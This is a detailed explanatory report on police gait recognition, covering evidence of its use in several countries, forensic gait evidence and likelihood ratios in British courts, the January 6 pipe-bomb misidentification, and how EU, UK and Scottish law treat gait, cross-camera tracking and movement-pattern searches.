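Research from police institutions suggests that gait recognition was not yet routine. *Video-based Gait Assisted Investigation Inspection* (Feng, 2024) says that examining gait in video depends mainly on the examiner's observation and experience, so examiners can disagree about the same person. Feng works at China's police university and the ministry's forensic centre, and should know how investigators work. However, the paper's comment is about closely examining a person's walk, and police could still use software to search for candidates first.

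Ma and Dai (2024), from another police university, write in *Deep Gait Recognition Based on Video Residual Neural Network* that most methods do well on indoor data and poorly on newer outdoor data. The ministry has helped pay for work on better methods, including the one Li, Dai and Yan (2025) describe in *Gait recognition algorithm based on 3D-CNN and integrated Transformer*. On airport security, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still write of the technology's "potential" to help identify suspects in *Deep learning-based gait recognition methods and its applications in civil aviation security*.

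### Japan, India and other countries

The Associated Press reported in 2018 that Osaka University professors had been working with Japan's National Police Agency since 2013 on a pilot of gait recognition software. The AP did not report how many cases the pilot covered or whether it led to any arrests, and a 2018 report cannot show whether Japanese police use the software now.

In the Indian case, police in Nagpur arrested a man in October 2026, within four days of an attack on an elderly woman. They told reporters that he often changed his clothes or disguise, which would explain why they paid attention to his walk. The Hitavada does not say whether software or officers compared the walks. Officers seem more likely, because software would have needed a named recording of his walk to identify him, and the newspaper mentions none. Police also linked him to five other cases, but did so while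 questioning him.

The evidence for Israel concerns a company, FST Biometrics, rather than the police. The company tried to sell gait recognition and closed in 2018. A former member of its advisory board told the Associated Press that it had run into technical difficulties and infighting. Its failure shows that the technology was hard to turn into a product at the time, but not what Israeli security agencies use.

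In Britain, the documented police use is forensic gait analysis by human experts. British universities study automated recognition. The US government has funded research for decades, most recently through the BRIAR programme on long-range recognition, but this funding does not show that it uses the technology in public places.

Huang said in 2019 that Watrix was talking to security companies from Russia, India, Singapore, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. This is a vendor's account of sales talks, so it does not establish that police in any of these countries use gait recognition. It is also unclear whether police in the Gulf states use it.

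### The gap between gait and face recognition

Police use of face recognition is far easier to measure. According to Statewatch's *England* (2026), at least 14 forces in England and Wales have used live face recognition. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one per 19,000 scans. In London, 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests, about one per 39,000. The government plans to increase the number of face recognition vans from 10 to 50.

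Some of the British figures cannot be checked. London's Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million people scanned in Croydon, but had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch wrote about it. Still, the British public has figures to question, while the reports and standards on gait recognition in China, Japan and India contain no comparable counts of scans, arrests or errors.

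One explanation for the gap is that gait recognition adds little to what the police already have. They already hold named photographs that they can use for face recognition, and British forces generally build their watchlists from custody photos. To search by gait, a force usually has to record people walking first. When the face is hidden, systems like Xuchang's can match people by body and clothing.

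Gait recognition may also need better footage than its sellers suggest. The Beijing draft requires full high-definition video at 25 frames per second, showing a clear outline of the body and at least two complete gait cycles. A gait cycle runs from one heel strike to the next by the same foot. Much of the blurred or partly blocked footage on which investigators want to use gait recognition would fail these requirements.

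The other explanation is that gait recognition is harder to notice. Passersby can see a police van with face recognition cameras, but gait software can search recordings from existing cameras. Suspects may never learn that the software led officers to them, especially if the police then find other evidence.

There is no sign of large-scale live gait searches, which fits the first explanation better, because a system that regularly sent officers to stop people would be hard to hide. Police could still be running many searches of recorded footage in individual investigations without attracting notice. The 2024 police standard makes it unlikely that the ministry considers gait useless. If forces follow the standard, they will also build the galleries of named people that gait recognition has lacked, which will reduce one of face recognition's main advantages.

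## When gait is used as evidence against a named person

Police can treat a weak gait match as a lead and check it before acting, but a jury has to decide whether the defendant is the person in the footage, and a mistake can send the defendant to prison. In British courts, gait evidence has come from human examiners who compare videos by eye, not from recognition software.

### How an examiner compares two walks

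In a Belfast murder trial, the prosecution wanted an examiner to compare the defendant's walk with that of a person filmed outside the victim's home close to the time of her death. The trial judge, Scoffield (2022), described the examiner's method in *The Queen v Raymond O’Neill* and explained why the jury could hear her evidence.

The examiner starts with "questioned footage" of the unknown person and "reference footage" of the defendant. She generally wants six full steps, three with each foot. For each video she fills in the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, a long spreadsheet that practitioners created in 2019. If a foot turns outwards, for example, she records whether this is slight or marked, whether it happens on some steps or most, and whether it affects only one side. She completes the two spreadsheets separately and then compares them.

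Next, she has to judge how strong the shared features are as evidence. A feature that half the population has is weak evidence, while a rare one could be strong. Examiners rely on experience because there is so little data on how common each feature is. The Belfast examiner calculated no numbers and gave no single feature extra weight.

Finally, she weighs two propositions, that the videos show the same person and that they do not, and picks a phrase from a published scale. She chose "limited support" for the first, which was the lowest level of support and one step above finding that the analysis was no help.

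Another expert, Ivan Birch, had reached the same conclusion about the footage in 2015. By 2019 he thought someone should analyse it again with newer methods, but he declined to do so himself because his earlier work might bias him.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists can express the strength of a comparison as a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence E would be if the two videos showed the same person with how probable it would be if they showed different people:

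LR = P(E | same person) / P(E | different people).

Suppose the walker and the defendant share a set of features that 1 person in 50 has. If the defendant is the walker, the features should almost certainly match, so the probability of a match is about 1. If he is not, the probability is 1 in 50, or 0.02. Dividing 1 by 0.02 gives a ratio of 50, so the match is about 50 times more likely if he is the walker than if he is not.

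The odds that he is guilty equal this ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone looked at his gait, so a ratio of 50 does not by itself make him 50 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. If 10,000 people could have committed the crime and nothing else distinguishes them, the odds before the gait evidence are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of about 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about 200 innocent people in the pool also have these features.

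The other evidence in the case determines the size of the pool, and it matters as much as the gait comparison does:

| Likelihood ratio | 20 possible suspects | 1,000 possible suspects | 10,000 possible suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 72% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% | 9% |

In practice, an examiner rarely knows the top or the bottom of the fraction. The top may be well below 1, because one person's walk varies from day to day, and the bottom requires the missing data on how common the features are. An examiner also cannot simply multiply the frequencies of several features, because some of them tend to occur together. If 1 person in 10 takes long steps and 1 in 10 walks fast, far more than 1 in 100 may do both.

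### Why a 94% match is not a likelihood ratio

A "94% match" from gait recognition software is usually a similarity score, which measures how alike two recordings are. Recordings of two strangers can be very alike. If one person takes steps of 70 centimetres and the other takes steps of 66, the shorter step is 94% as long as the longer one, but that is not enough to conclude that they are the same person.

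The same score can correspond to different likelihood ratios, so the developer has to test the software on many pairs of recordings to find out which ratio applies. Suppose 90% of pairs that show the same person score at least 94. A score in that range has a likelihood ratio of only 3 if 30% of pairs that show different people also score that high, but 100 if 0.9% do.

Software can pass such a test. In the long-range trials of the FarSight system, the gait component accepted 66.3% of true pairs and 0.1% of false ones, so a match at that threshold was about 660 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one. That is strong evidence, but if 10,000 people were equally likely to be the person in the footage, a match would raise the probability that it was the suspect to only about 6%. The ratio applies only to similar footage and similar people. It would probably be lower if everyone compared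 with the suspect had the same height and build, as the people police consider often do.

### What scientists and courts have said

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a primer on forensic gait analysis for courts in November 2017. Its summary, which Scoffield quotes in full, calls the supporting scientific evidence "extremely limited". It found no evidence that gait is unique at the level of detail examiners can measure, no credible database of how common gait features are, no verified error rates and no standard method. It also says that any conclusion stronger than "weak support" is hard to justify.

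The primer noted that there were no published black-box studies either. In such a study, researchers who know the right answers give examiners pairs of videos and count their mistakes. At the Belfast trial, the examiner said that peer-reviewed research, including a study of her own, had found the Sheffield tool reliable. She also disputed a failure rate in the primer. But the ruling contains no error rate for her or for the method. Two examiners could record the same features and still be wrong about whose walk it is, so agreement between them cannot replace a count of wrong answers. A good test would use poor street footage and include many pairs of strangers with similar builds.

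British courts first accepted gait evidence in a 2000 trial at London's Old Bailey, long before the primer appeared. The main English appeal ruling is the Court of Appeal's *Otway v R* (2011). The defence objected that the method was subjective, unreliable and lacked a database. According to Scoffield, the appeal judges rejected these arguments, noting that no expert had contradicted the evidence. They allowed gait to support a circumstantial case if the witness could show the jury the features. A second appeal, in 2014, also favoured gait evidence. The law firm EBR Attridge (2019) reports that in one gait case the Court of Appeal declined to endorse such evidence in general but held that the trial judge had been entitled to admit it.

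The courts also allow some witnesses without training in gait analysis to identify people partly by their walk. LCCSA's *R v Priyankrai Savalia* (2011), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, reports the Court of Appeal's ruling that a witness who has gained special knowledge of crime footage by studying it at length can identify a defendant from a combination of factors that includes build and gait. Such a witness may know the walk well after hours of viewing, but may also know whom the police suspect, which could bias the identification.

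The courts have been stricter about wording. In *T, Regina v* (2010), the Court of Appeal said that an expert whose view is subjective should tell the jury so and should avoid the word "scientific", which suggests more precision than the method has. The Forensic Science Regulator's 2020 code requires gait examiners to use a published scale and to consider two opposing propositions. These requirements make reports easier to compare, but they don't show how often the reports' conclusions are right.

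Scoffield admitted the Belfast evidence for three main reasons: British courts had repeatedly accepted gait analysis, the code and the Sheffield tool had since given the field a standard method, and the defence had called no expert to support the primer's criticisms. The legal test was whether the field was "sufficiently organised or recognised" to count as a reliable body of knowledge. Repeated acceptance by courts is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because *Otway* itself had relied on the lack of an opposing expert, and courts can keep accepting a method on this basis without anyone measuring how often it is wrong.

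The judge was more convincing in holding that "limited support" still has some value as evidence. If the comparison would have excluded some other people, failing to exclude the defendant slightly strengthens the case against him, even though an earlier judge in the case had said that Birch's analysis showed only that he could not be excluded. Scoffield also warned the jury about the method's limits and told them that the features should be ones they could see for themselves.

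A court in Victoria, Australia, reached a different result in *R v Crupi* (2020), after the primer had appeared. Scoffield reports that the judge did not accept the witness as an expert and excluded the evidence. The witness had called the two walks "remarkably similar", and the judge thought this phrase created the greatest risk that a jury would give the evidence too much weight. Like a similarity percentage, the phrase doesn't indicate how many other people walk that way.

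### The January 6 pipe-bomb case

On the evening of 5 January 2021, somebody in a grey hoodie and a face mask left two pipe bombs in Washington, one near the Democratic Party's headquarters and one near the Republican Party's. Neither bomb exploded, and both were found the next day, around the time a crowd broke into the Capitol grounds. The FBI could not identify the person for almost five years.

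On 8 November 2025, Blaze Media's *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025) named a woman as the likely bomber. The conservative outlet reported that software had compared her knee bend, hip extension, speed, step length, cadence and "variance" with the suspect's and found a 94% match. The analyst who ran the program raised the figure to 96% to 98% based on his own visual judgement. The article names neither the analyst nor the program, and it does not explain what the percentage measures.

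The clip showed the suspect in an alley at about 8:16 p.m. The main reference footage came from Capitol security cameras the next day, and Blaze also used a 2017 recording of the woman playing sport. Blaze did not use the version of the suspect clip that the FBI had released. It described its copy as clearer and smoother, but Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* reported that Blaze had not published the footage, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

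Even with perfect video, the 94% would have meant little. The six listed measures include speed, step length and cadence, but speed is the product of the other two, so it adds no information. All three also change when a person hurries. The suspect was carrying a backpack, which can alter posture. Most importantly, the article reports no comparison with anyone else. If the analyst had run a hundred other officers through the program, the result would have been interesting if all of them had scored below 60, but worthless if thirty had scored above 94.

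Blaze also said it had connected the woman to the suspect through her distinctive walk, a slight limp and her height. If she was singled out partly because her walk resembled the suspect's, the software's finding that the walks were similar partly repeated that comparison. Two other unnamed sources agreed with the match, but they had seen the software's result first. Birch had stepped aside in Belfast to avoid much the same problem.

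CBS News soon reported that the accused woman had video of herself at home, playing with her puppies, when the suspect was planting the bombs. Straight Arrow News cited a 2023 warning from the American Bar Association that gait analysis cannot identify a suspect or provide conclusive proof, although it can support other evidence once investigators have a suspect.

FBI agents arrested another man, Brian Cole Jr. of Virginia, on 4 December 2025, and Blaze retracted its article shortly afterwards. *What's Not Being Said About the Alleged Pipe Bomber* (emptywheel, 2025) quotes the arrest affidavit, which cites phone records showing seven contacts between Cole's phone and nearby towers from 7:39 to 8:24 p.m. Such records can show what area a phone was in, but not who was carrying it. Prosecutors also say Cole kept bomb components, searched online for how to make a pipe bomb and confessed on video.

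### The lawsuit and the FBI search

In 2026, the woman sued Blaze Media, two of its former reporters and their new publication for defamation. According to Blaze Media (2026), her complaint alleges that the outlet's investigation "induced" the FBI to investigate her, and that the defendants then presented the FBI's interest as independent confirmation. If so, a single gait comparison came to look like two separate pieces of evidence.

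The search she describes took place on 6 November 2025, two days before the article appeared. The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* reports her allegation that one of the reporters had already shared his claims with staff of the Director of National Intelligence, whose office drafted a memo naming her as a possible suspect. He had also begun to promote his findings on a podcast. According to the complaint, FBI agents asked to look for a pair of shoes, then arrived with drawn guns, bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter overhead. They allegedly searched her home for hours and gave her a polygraph test that lasted into the early morning. Her employer put her on leave, and she returned to work a few weeks later. The FBI declined to comment on the suit.

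These details are allegations, but the government has since supported the central one. Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026) quotes a Justice Department filing of 28 August 2026, in which prosecutors wrote that the FBI had found "zero evidence" connecting the woman to the bombs and had investigated her only because of the retracted Blaze story. Given the dates, they must have meant the reporting behind the story rather than the published article. The filing gives the prosecution's account and is not a court finding.

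Blaze calls the suit meritless and says the First Amendment and Virginia law protect its reporting. Its lawyer also points to a claim by Cole's defence team that the woman failed the polygraph. But a later Blaze Media article, *Pipe bomb suspect Brian Cole's defense hits prosecutors with unexpected demands*, states that the FBI has officially cleared her. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claims yet.

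### The case against Cole

Cole has pleaded not guilty. In July 2026 the judge set his trial for 16 February 2027, according to ABC News' *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026), and ruled that President Trump's pardons for the Capitol riot do not cover him.

The confession is in dispute. Prosecutors say that Cole admitted the crimes in an interview lasting hours and said that "something just snapped" (Bloomberg Government, *Suspect in DC Pipe Bomb Case Ordered Detained Before Trial*). In late September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to throw out everything he told the FBI on the day of his arrest (Raw Story, 2026, *FBI kept alleged DC pipe bomber from judge until mental break led*). They say that agents coerced him, and that he is autistic and broke down during the questioning (MacKinnon, 2026, *Feds used 'psychological' coercion to strong-arm confession out of autistic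 J6 pipe*). The government now alleges that he confessed a second time, to his parents on a recorded line. His parents spoke publicly about the accusation for the first time in November (Barlow, 2026, *Parents of accused Jan. 6 pipe bomber speak out after government claims*).

The woman has an alibi and the FBI has cleared her, but Cole's lawyers want to argue that she planted the bombs. The Washington Examiner's *FBI investigated former Capitol Police officer in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* reports that they have sought subpoenas for her, her boyfriend and a podiatrist whom they connect with the gait analysis. Prosecutors opposed a renewed request in their August filing and called it a fishing expedition. A defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, so a gait comparison far too weak to convict the woman could still help Cole if the judge lets the jury hear it.

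## Whether European and British law covers gait and movement

European and British law covers gait recognition, because the legal definitions of biometric data include behaviour. Cross-camera tracking is harder to classify, because its status depends on what the software compares and what counts as identifying someone. Records of a car's movements are usually personal data but not biometric data, so weaker rules apply to them.

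### When a walk becomes biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies, while its Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and prosecutors. Both laws, adopted in 2016, define biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

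Gait easily meets the requirement about characteristics, because walking is behaviour and the proportions of a silhouette are physical. Plain video does not meet the requirement about technical processing. Footage from a station camera becomes biometric data only when software converts it into a form that can be matched, such as an embedding. A police force can therefore store months of footage under the ordinary rules, and the stricter rules begin to apply when it runs a gait search.

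Those stricter rules also depend on purpose. They apply only when biometric data is used to identify a person uniquely, so they do not cover a physiotherapist measuring a patient's stride, although the patient's records are similarly protected because they are health data. Under the Directive, police may process biometric data to identify people only where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place, and they normally need a basis in EU or national law.

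In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the strict-necessity test to a Bulgarian law on fingerprints, photographs and DNA. It held that police may not systematically collect such data from everyone accused of an intentional offence without showing that the collection is strictly necessary. China's 2025 police standard makes it possible to film the walk of everyone in custody. A European police force that wanted to do the same would face the same objection.

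### An embedding of body and clothes

A tracking system that stores only labels such as "red coat, black rucksack" does not hold biometric data, because clothes are not characteristics of the body and thousands of people may fit the labels. Adding "tall" or "heavy build" describes a physical characteristic, but not one that identifies a single person.

Re-identification systems usually compare embeddings, though, and an embedding of a clothed person combines information about clothing and body. The vendor may not know how much each contributes. One way to find out is to test the system on people who have changed clothes. Nir and colleagues' system still ranked the right person first in most such searches, which it could not have done from clothes alone. A system that fails completely after a change of outfit is more likely to be matching only clothes. A high score on people in the same clothes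 doesn't show whether the system also uses their bodies.

"Unique identification" does not require a name, according to Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. In the Board's example, a shop stores templates of customers' physical characteristics so that it can recognise them at other billboards and keep showing them tailored adverts. The Board treats this as biometric identification, even though the shop never learns who the customers are. By that reasoning, a police system that recognises an unnamed person's body at a second camera also uses biometric data.

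The definition sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor would have a weak defence if it argued that its matches are too unreliable to identify anyone uniquely. An operator who uses the software to decide which sightings show the same person is relying on it to identify people uniquely. The vendor has a stronger case if its system compares only coats and bags.

Even then, data protection law applies whenever the footage relates to someone the police can identify. The police need a lawful purpose and may not keep more data than that purpose requires, but they do not have to meet the strict-necessity test.

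### Identification under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines biometric data without the GDPR's wording about unique identification. On its face, this makes it easier for a body-and-clothing embedding to count as biometric data. But under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its binding articles, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, so the difference may be small.

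The Act's main surveillance rules concern remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A recital lists gait, posture and body shape among the relevant human features.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give gait recognition through CCTV as an example of remote biometric identification, where "the videos are automatically checked for matches with previously captured templates". The Commission adds that a system is not illegal just because it is listed as an example. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

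The European Commission is less clear about tracking. It writes that systems for following people, for instance to see which way a suspect escapes, "can also be included in the definition of biometric identification". It infers this from the Act's wording, which allows police to use live identification for the "localisation" of certain suspects. But a few paragraphs later it calls a reference database "indispensable", and a tracking system may have no database of known people.

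The two statements are compatible if a reference database can be very small or nameless. When police compare one image of a fleeing suspect with live feeds from other cameras, that image serves as a watchlist with one entry. The definition requires stored biometric data and does not mention names. But it also refers to "establishing the identity" of a person, and a defender of the system could argue that tracking does not do this, since the police may know no more about who the suspect is at the tenth camera than at the first. Whether the definition covers cross-camera tracking is therefore arguable, and the case for including it is strongest when police are following one chosen person live.

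The Act treats one-to-one comparison, which it calls verification, separately from identification. The Commission's example is an e-gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport. Comparing a burglar's walk with that of one suspect already in custody fits the definition of remote biometric identification poorly, because it involves no search. The Law Enforcement Directive still applies to the comparison.

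### Live searches and searches of recordings

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or the threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Burglary is not on the list, so police could not use live gait recognition to look for a burglary suspect in a crowd.

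Each exception needs a national law, and according to the European Commission, police may not use these systems in a country that has passed none. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The ban does not apply to selling the systems, and separate export rules govern what European companies may sell abroad. The ban also does not apply at border control points, which do not count as publicly accessible, but it does apply on the street leading to one.

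The Commission distinguishes live use from later use by asking whether the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Screening everyone who arrives at a concert is real-time use, but searching the footage afterwards to find out who caused an incident is not. This test works badly for cross-camera tracking, because a pedestrian leaves each camera's view within seconds. If "place" meant a single camera's view, police could follow someone from half a minute behind and call every search retrospective. The Commission also describes real-time systems as a means of tracking people's movements, which suggests that it means a wider area.

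Later searches are legal but classed as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or similar authority for permission within 48 hours at the latest. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, and they may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on the system's output. Two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for the police.

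The permission rule does not apply to the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. This exception matters a great deal for gait recognition because it probably covers the search for which police would most want the technology. If investigators have film of a hooded burglar, their first search of a gait gallery to identify him would probably need no authorisation.

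These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay includes law enforcement systems. The rules for later searches of recordings are among the duties for high-risk systems, so until then a European police force that searches them by gait is governed mainly by the Law Enforcement Directive and national law.

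The ban on real-time use stayed in force. The amendment also created new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They are points (ba) and (bb) in the Act's list of banned practices, separate from the point on biometric identification.

### Sorting people by walk, clothes or route

A system can also use someone's walk to put them in a category without identifying them. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or philosophical convictions, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission says that such categories can be based on gait, but it excludes clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses". The ban would therefore cover software that claimed to detect religion from a person's walk,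 but not software that inferred it from a headscarf.

The list omits health, so a system that picked out people with a particular illness by their gait would not be banned. It would be high-risk, because health is among the sensitive characteristics that the GDPR protects. The Act also lets police label and filter lawfully acquired biometric images, for example by hair colour, so it would allow much of what an attribute search does.

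Another provision bans building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. Because it covers only faces, it doesn't stop a company from extracting the gait of everyone on a city's cameras, as the Beijing draft standard proposes. Data protection law would make such a project very hard to justify in Europe, but there is no obvious reason for the ban to leave out gait, which the legislators mention elsewhere.

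Movement-pattern search falls outside nearly all of these rules. The Commission reads biometric data as including behavioural characteristics only if they are "based on biometric features", and a list of number plates and places contains nothing about the body. On that reading, a driver's routine is not biometric data, even though it is behaviour in the everyday sense and may well single the driver out.

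The law on profiling fits such searches better. The GDPR and the Directive both define profiling as automated processing that evaluates people, including their "location or movements". The AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. The US Border Patrol's programme, which flags drivers for their route alone, is outside EU law, but a European version could well be illegal. The ban does not apply if the software supports a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A search for every car seen near three burglaries starts from such facts, and it lists past sightings instead of predicting anything.

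The AI Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whichever body operates them. An intelligence service could therefore run live gait recognition in a railway station without breaking the Act, although national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still bind it. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, if the service lent the system to detectives for a murder inquiry, the Act would apply to that use. The Act probably covers ordinary counter-terrorism policing too, since its real-time ban has an exception for terrorist threats that would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

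### A ban or permitted use

The EU's data protection authorities had wanted much stricter rules. In their Joint Opinion 5/2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban in publicly accessible spaces on automated recognition of human features, including gait, faces, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes. They also rejected the distinction between live and later use, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them later from recordings.

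The authorities' main concern was that people would lose their anonymity in public. Improving accuracy does not resolve this concern, because a more accurate system removes more anonymity. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on real-time use, but governments wanted exceptions, and the final Act includes them.

Supporters of permitted use reply that some harms justify the intrusion. The Act's recitals support this view where use is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest and the law defines the situations narrowly. British ministers point to results from Croydon. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed live cameras there led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year. The arrests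 are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence of their effect because it could have other causes.

Both figures are for faces, and no police force has published anything similar for gait. This matters legally as well as politically, because a measure that doesn't work can hardly be strictly necessary. If nearly every alert in a busy station would be false, as FarSight's open-set results imply, a force would struggle to defend live gait searches even without a ban. It could much more easily defend a search among the few people known to have left one building.

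### The existing rules in England and Wales

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but the Data Protection Act 2018 keeps the old EU definition of biometric data. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) quotes this definition and gives the example of technology that identifies unknown people by their voice or "the way they walk". The police therefore have to show that a gait search is strictly necessary.

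In the *Bridges* case, about live face recognition in South Wales, the High Court held in 2019 that police process the biometric data of everyone whose face they compare with a watchlist, even if the face does not match and they delete the data at once. The same reasoning would protect everyone who walks past a gait camera. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the South Wales scheme was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. No British law specifies whom police may put on a watchlist for gait recognition or where they may place the cameras.

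The best guide on tracking by clothes is the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It states that technology which recognises clothing, belongings or vehicles processes personal information if the purpose is to "identify or make decisions about particular people". Data protection law therefore covers a search for a red coat, or for a car's usual route, when it is done for that purpose. The ICO does not call clothing biometric, but it wants more specific rules because such searches can affect people significantly.

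The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, covers CCTV, number-plate readers and systems that process the images or information from them. It therefore applies to all three kinds of system, whether or not they use biometrics. But police and councils in England and Wales only have to "have regard to" the code, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. Private operators have no such duty.

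### The Home Office's proposed framework

The Home Office concluded in December 2025 that this patchwork was too hard to follow. Someone in Croydon wanting to know the legal basis for face recognition on their high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national police guidance document and the local force's own papers. Its consultation asked whether a new law should go beyond faces, and divided the technologies it might cover into three groups.

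Biometric technologies, such as gait recognition, match people by their bodies or behaviour. Inferential technologies interpret what someone is doing. One example is software that alerts the police when a person repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. Object recognition finds things such as hats, bags and cars, for example by searching hundreds of hours of CCTV for a particular jacket to trace the route of the violent suspect wearing it.

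The Home Office classes cross-camera tracking, which includes the jacket search, as non-biometric. That is correct if the software looks only for the jacket. If it compares embeddings of the whole person, it may also be matching build and posture, and the officer who typed "green jacket" would not know. A definition would cover this only if it were based on what the system compares rather than on what the user asks for, and applying it would require testing the system.

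The law-reform charity JUSTICE proposed avoiding the problem by defining the law's scope by function, so that it covers any policing tool that identifies, classifies, matches, monitors or profiles people. This definition would include all three kinds of system. The ICO also wanted broad coverage but warned that a framework general enough for every future technology might add little to data protection law, which is already general. The two positions seem reconcilable, because a function such as "recognising the same person in recordings from different places" is specific enough for Parliament to write rules about.

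The government replied on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises a statutory framework for the use of "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" by the police and other public bodies. Gait recognition should qualify as biometrics. The bill will determine how far "similar technologies" extends to tracking people by their clothes or searching vehicle records.

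The Home Office also promises independent tests for bias by age, gender or race, but does not list disability, the characteristic most likely to affect a gait system. It also promises a watchdog that would cover current and future technologies and could seek an injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. The most concrete new limit covers facial recognition alone, which police should use only where they believe wanted people could be present.

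William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and called it essential that Parliament can add technologies later. He also listed what the government had not explained, including how it would measure necessity and who would decide whether a technology works well enough to use. The second question matters more for gait recognition, which has far less evidence behind it than face recognition. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, when Webster commented on 17 November.

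### Scotland

Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner and defines biometric data more broadly than UK data protection law does. Under the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, biometric data are information about physical or behavioural characteristics that could establish someone's identity, alone or combined with other information. The definition expressly covers photographs and other recordings of the body, so film of a person walking can qualify before any software has processed it. The police must have regard to a code of practice on such data, which is a fairly weak duty, as in England.

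Despite the definition, the rest of Scottish policy is out of date. In September 2026 the commissioner, Brian Plastow, called for a new strategy on public surveillance because AI video analysis and live face recognition had outgrown a CCTV framework from 2011 (Liang (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*). His concern about video analysis is the relevant one here because a camera that a council installed to record a street can later supply footage for tracking people across a city.

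At the end of the month Plastow asked again for legislation, this time on live face recognition (O'Sullivan, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, 2026). A law limited to live face recognition would not change the legal position of gait. The Scottish government has said it intends to make sure police use of face recognition is lawful before any deployment begins (Computer Weekly, *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*, 2026).

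### The three systems under each law

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the three kinds of system. The AI Act entries are for systems that are not used exclusively for national security.

| Rules | Gait recognition | Cross-camera tracking | Movement-pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data protection law, EU and UK | Covered | Covered if the person is identifiable | Covered if records lead to a person |
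| Stricter rules for biometric data, EU and UK | Covered | Arguable: depends on whether the system compares bodies | Not covered |
| AI Act, real-time police ban | Covered | Arguable: depends on what counts as a reference database | Not covered |
| AI Act, later searches (from December 2027) | Covered, but a first search for a suspect may need no permission | Arguable, for the same reason | Not covered |
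| AI Act, ban on inferring race, beliefs or sexuality | Covered if the inference uses the walk | Arguable for body features, not covered for clothes | Not covered |
| AI Act, ban on predicting crime by profiling alone | Not covered when it only identifies | Not covered when it only tracks | Arguable: depends on whether it predicts |
| AI Act, ban on scraping images for recognition databases | Not covered: faces only | Not covered, unless it builds a face database | Not covered |
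| Surveillance camera code, England and Wales | Covered, weak duty | Covered, weak duty | Covered for camera and number-plate records, weak duty |
| Scottish biometrics code | Covered, weak duty | Covered for recordings of the body, arguable for clothing labels | Not covered |
| Proposed framework, England and Wales | Probably covered | Arguable until the bill appears | Arguable until the bill appears |

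## Whether American, Chinese and Indian law covers gait and movement

American laws that mention gait mostly apply to companies, and most American limits on police recognition technology mention only faces. The Constitution is therefore the main limit on police who track people by body, clothing or car, and in 2026 judges disagreed about how much it restricts them. Chinese law covers gait but leaves the police largely free to use it for public security. An Indian law on identifying suspects probably gives the police power to record gait.

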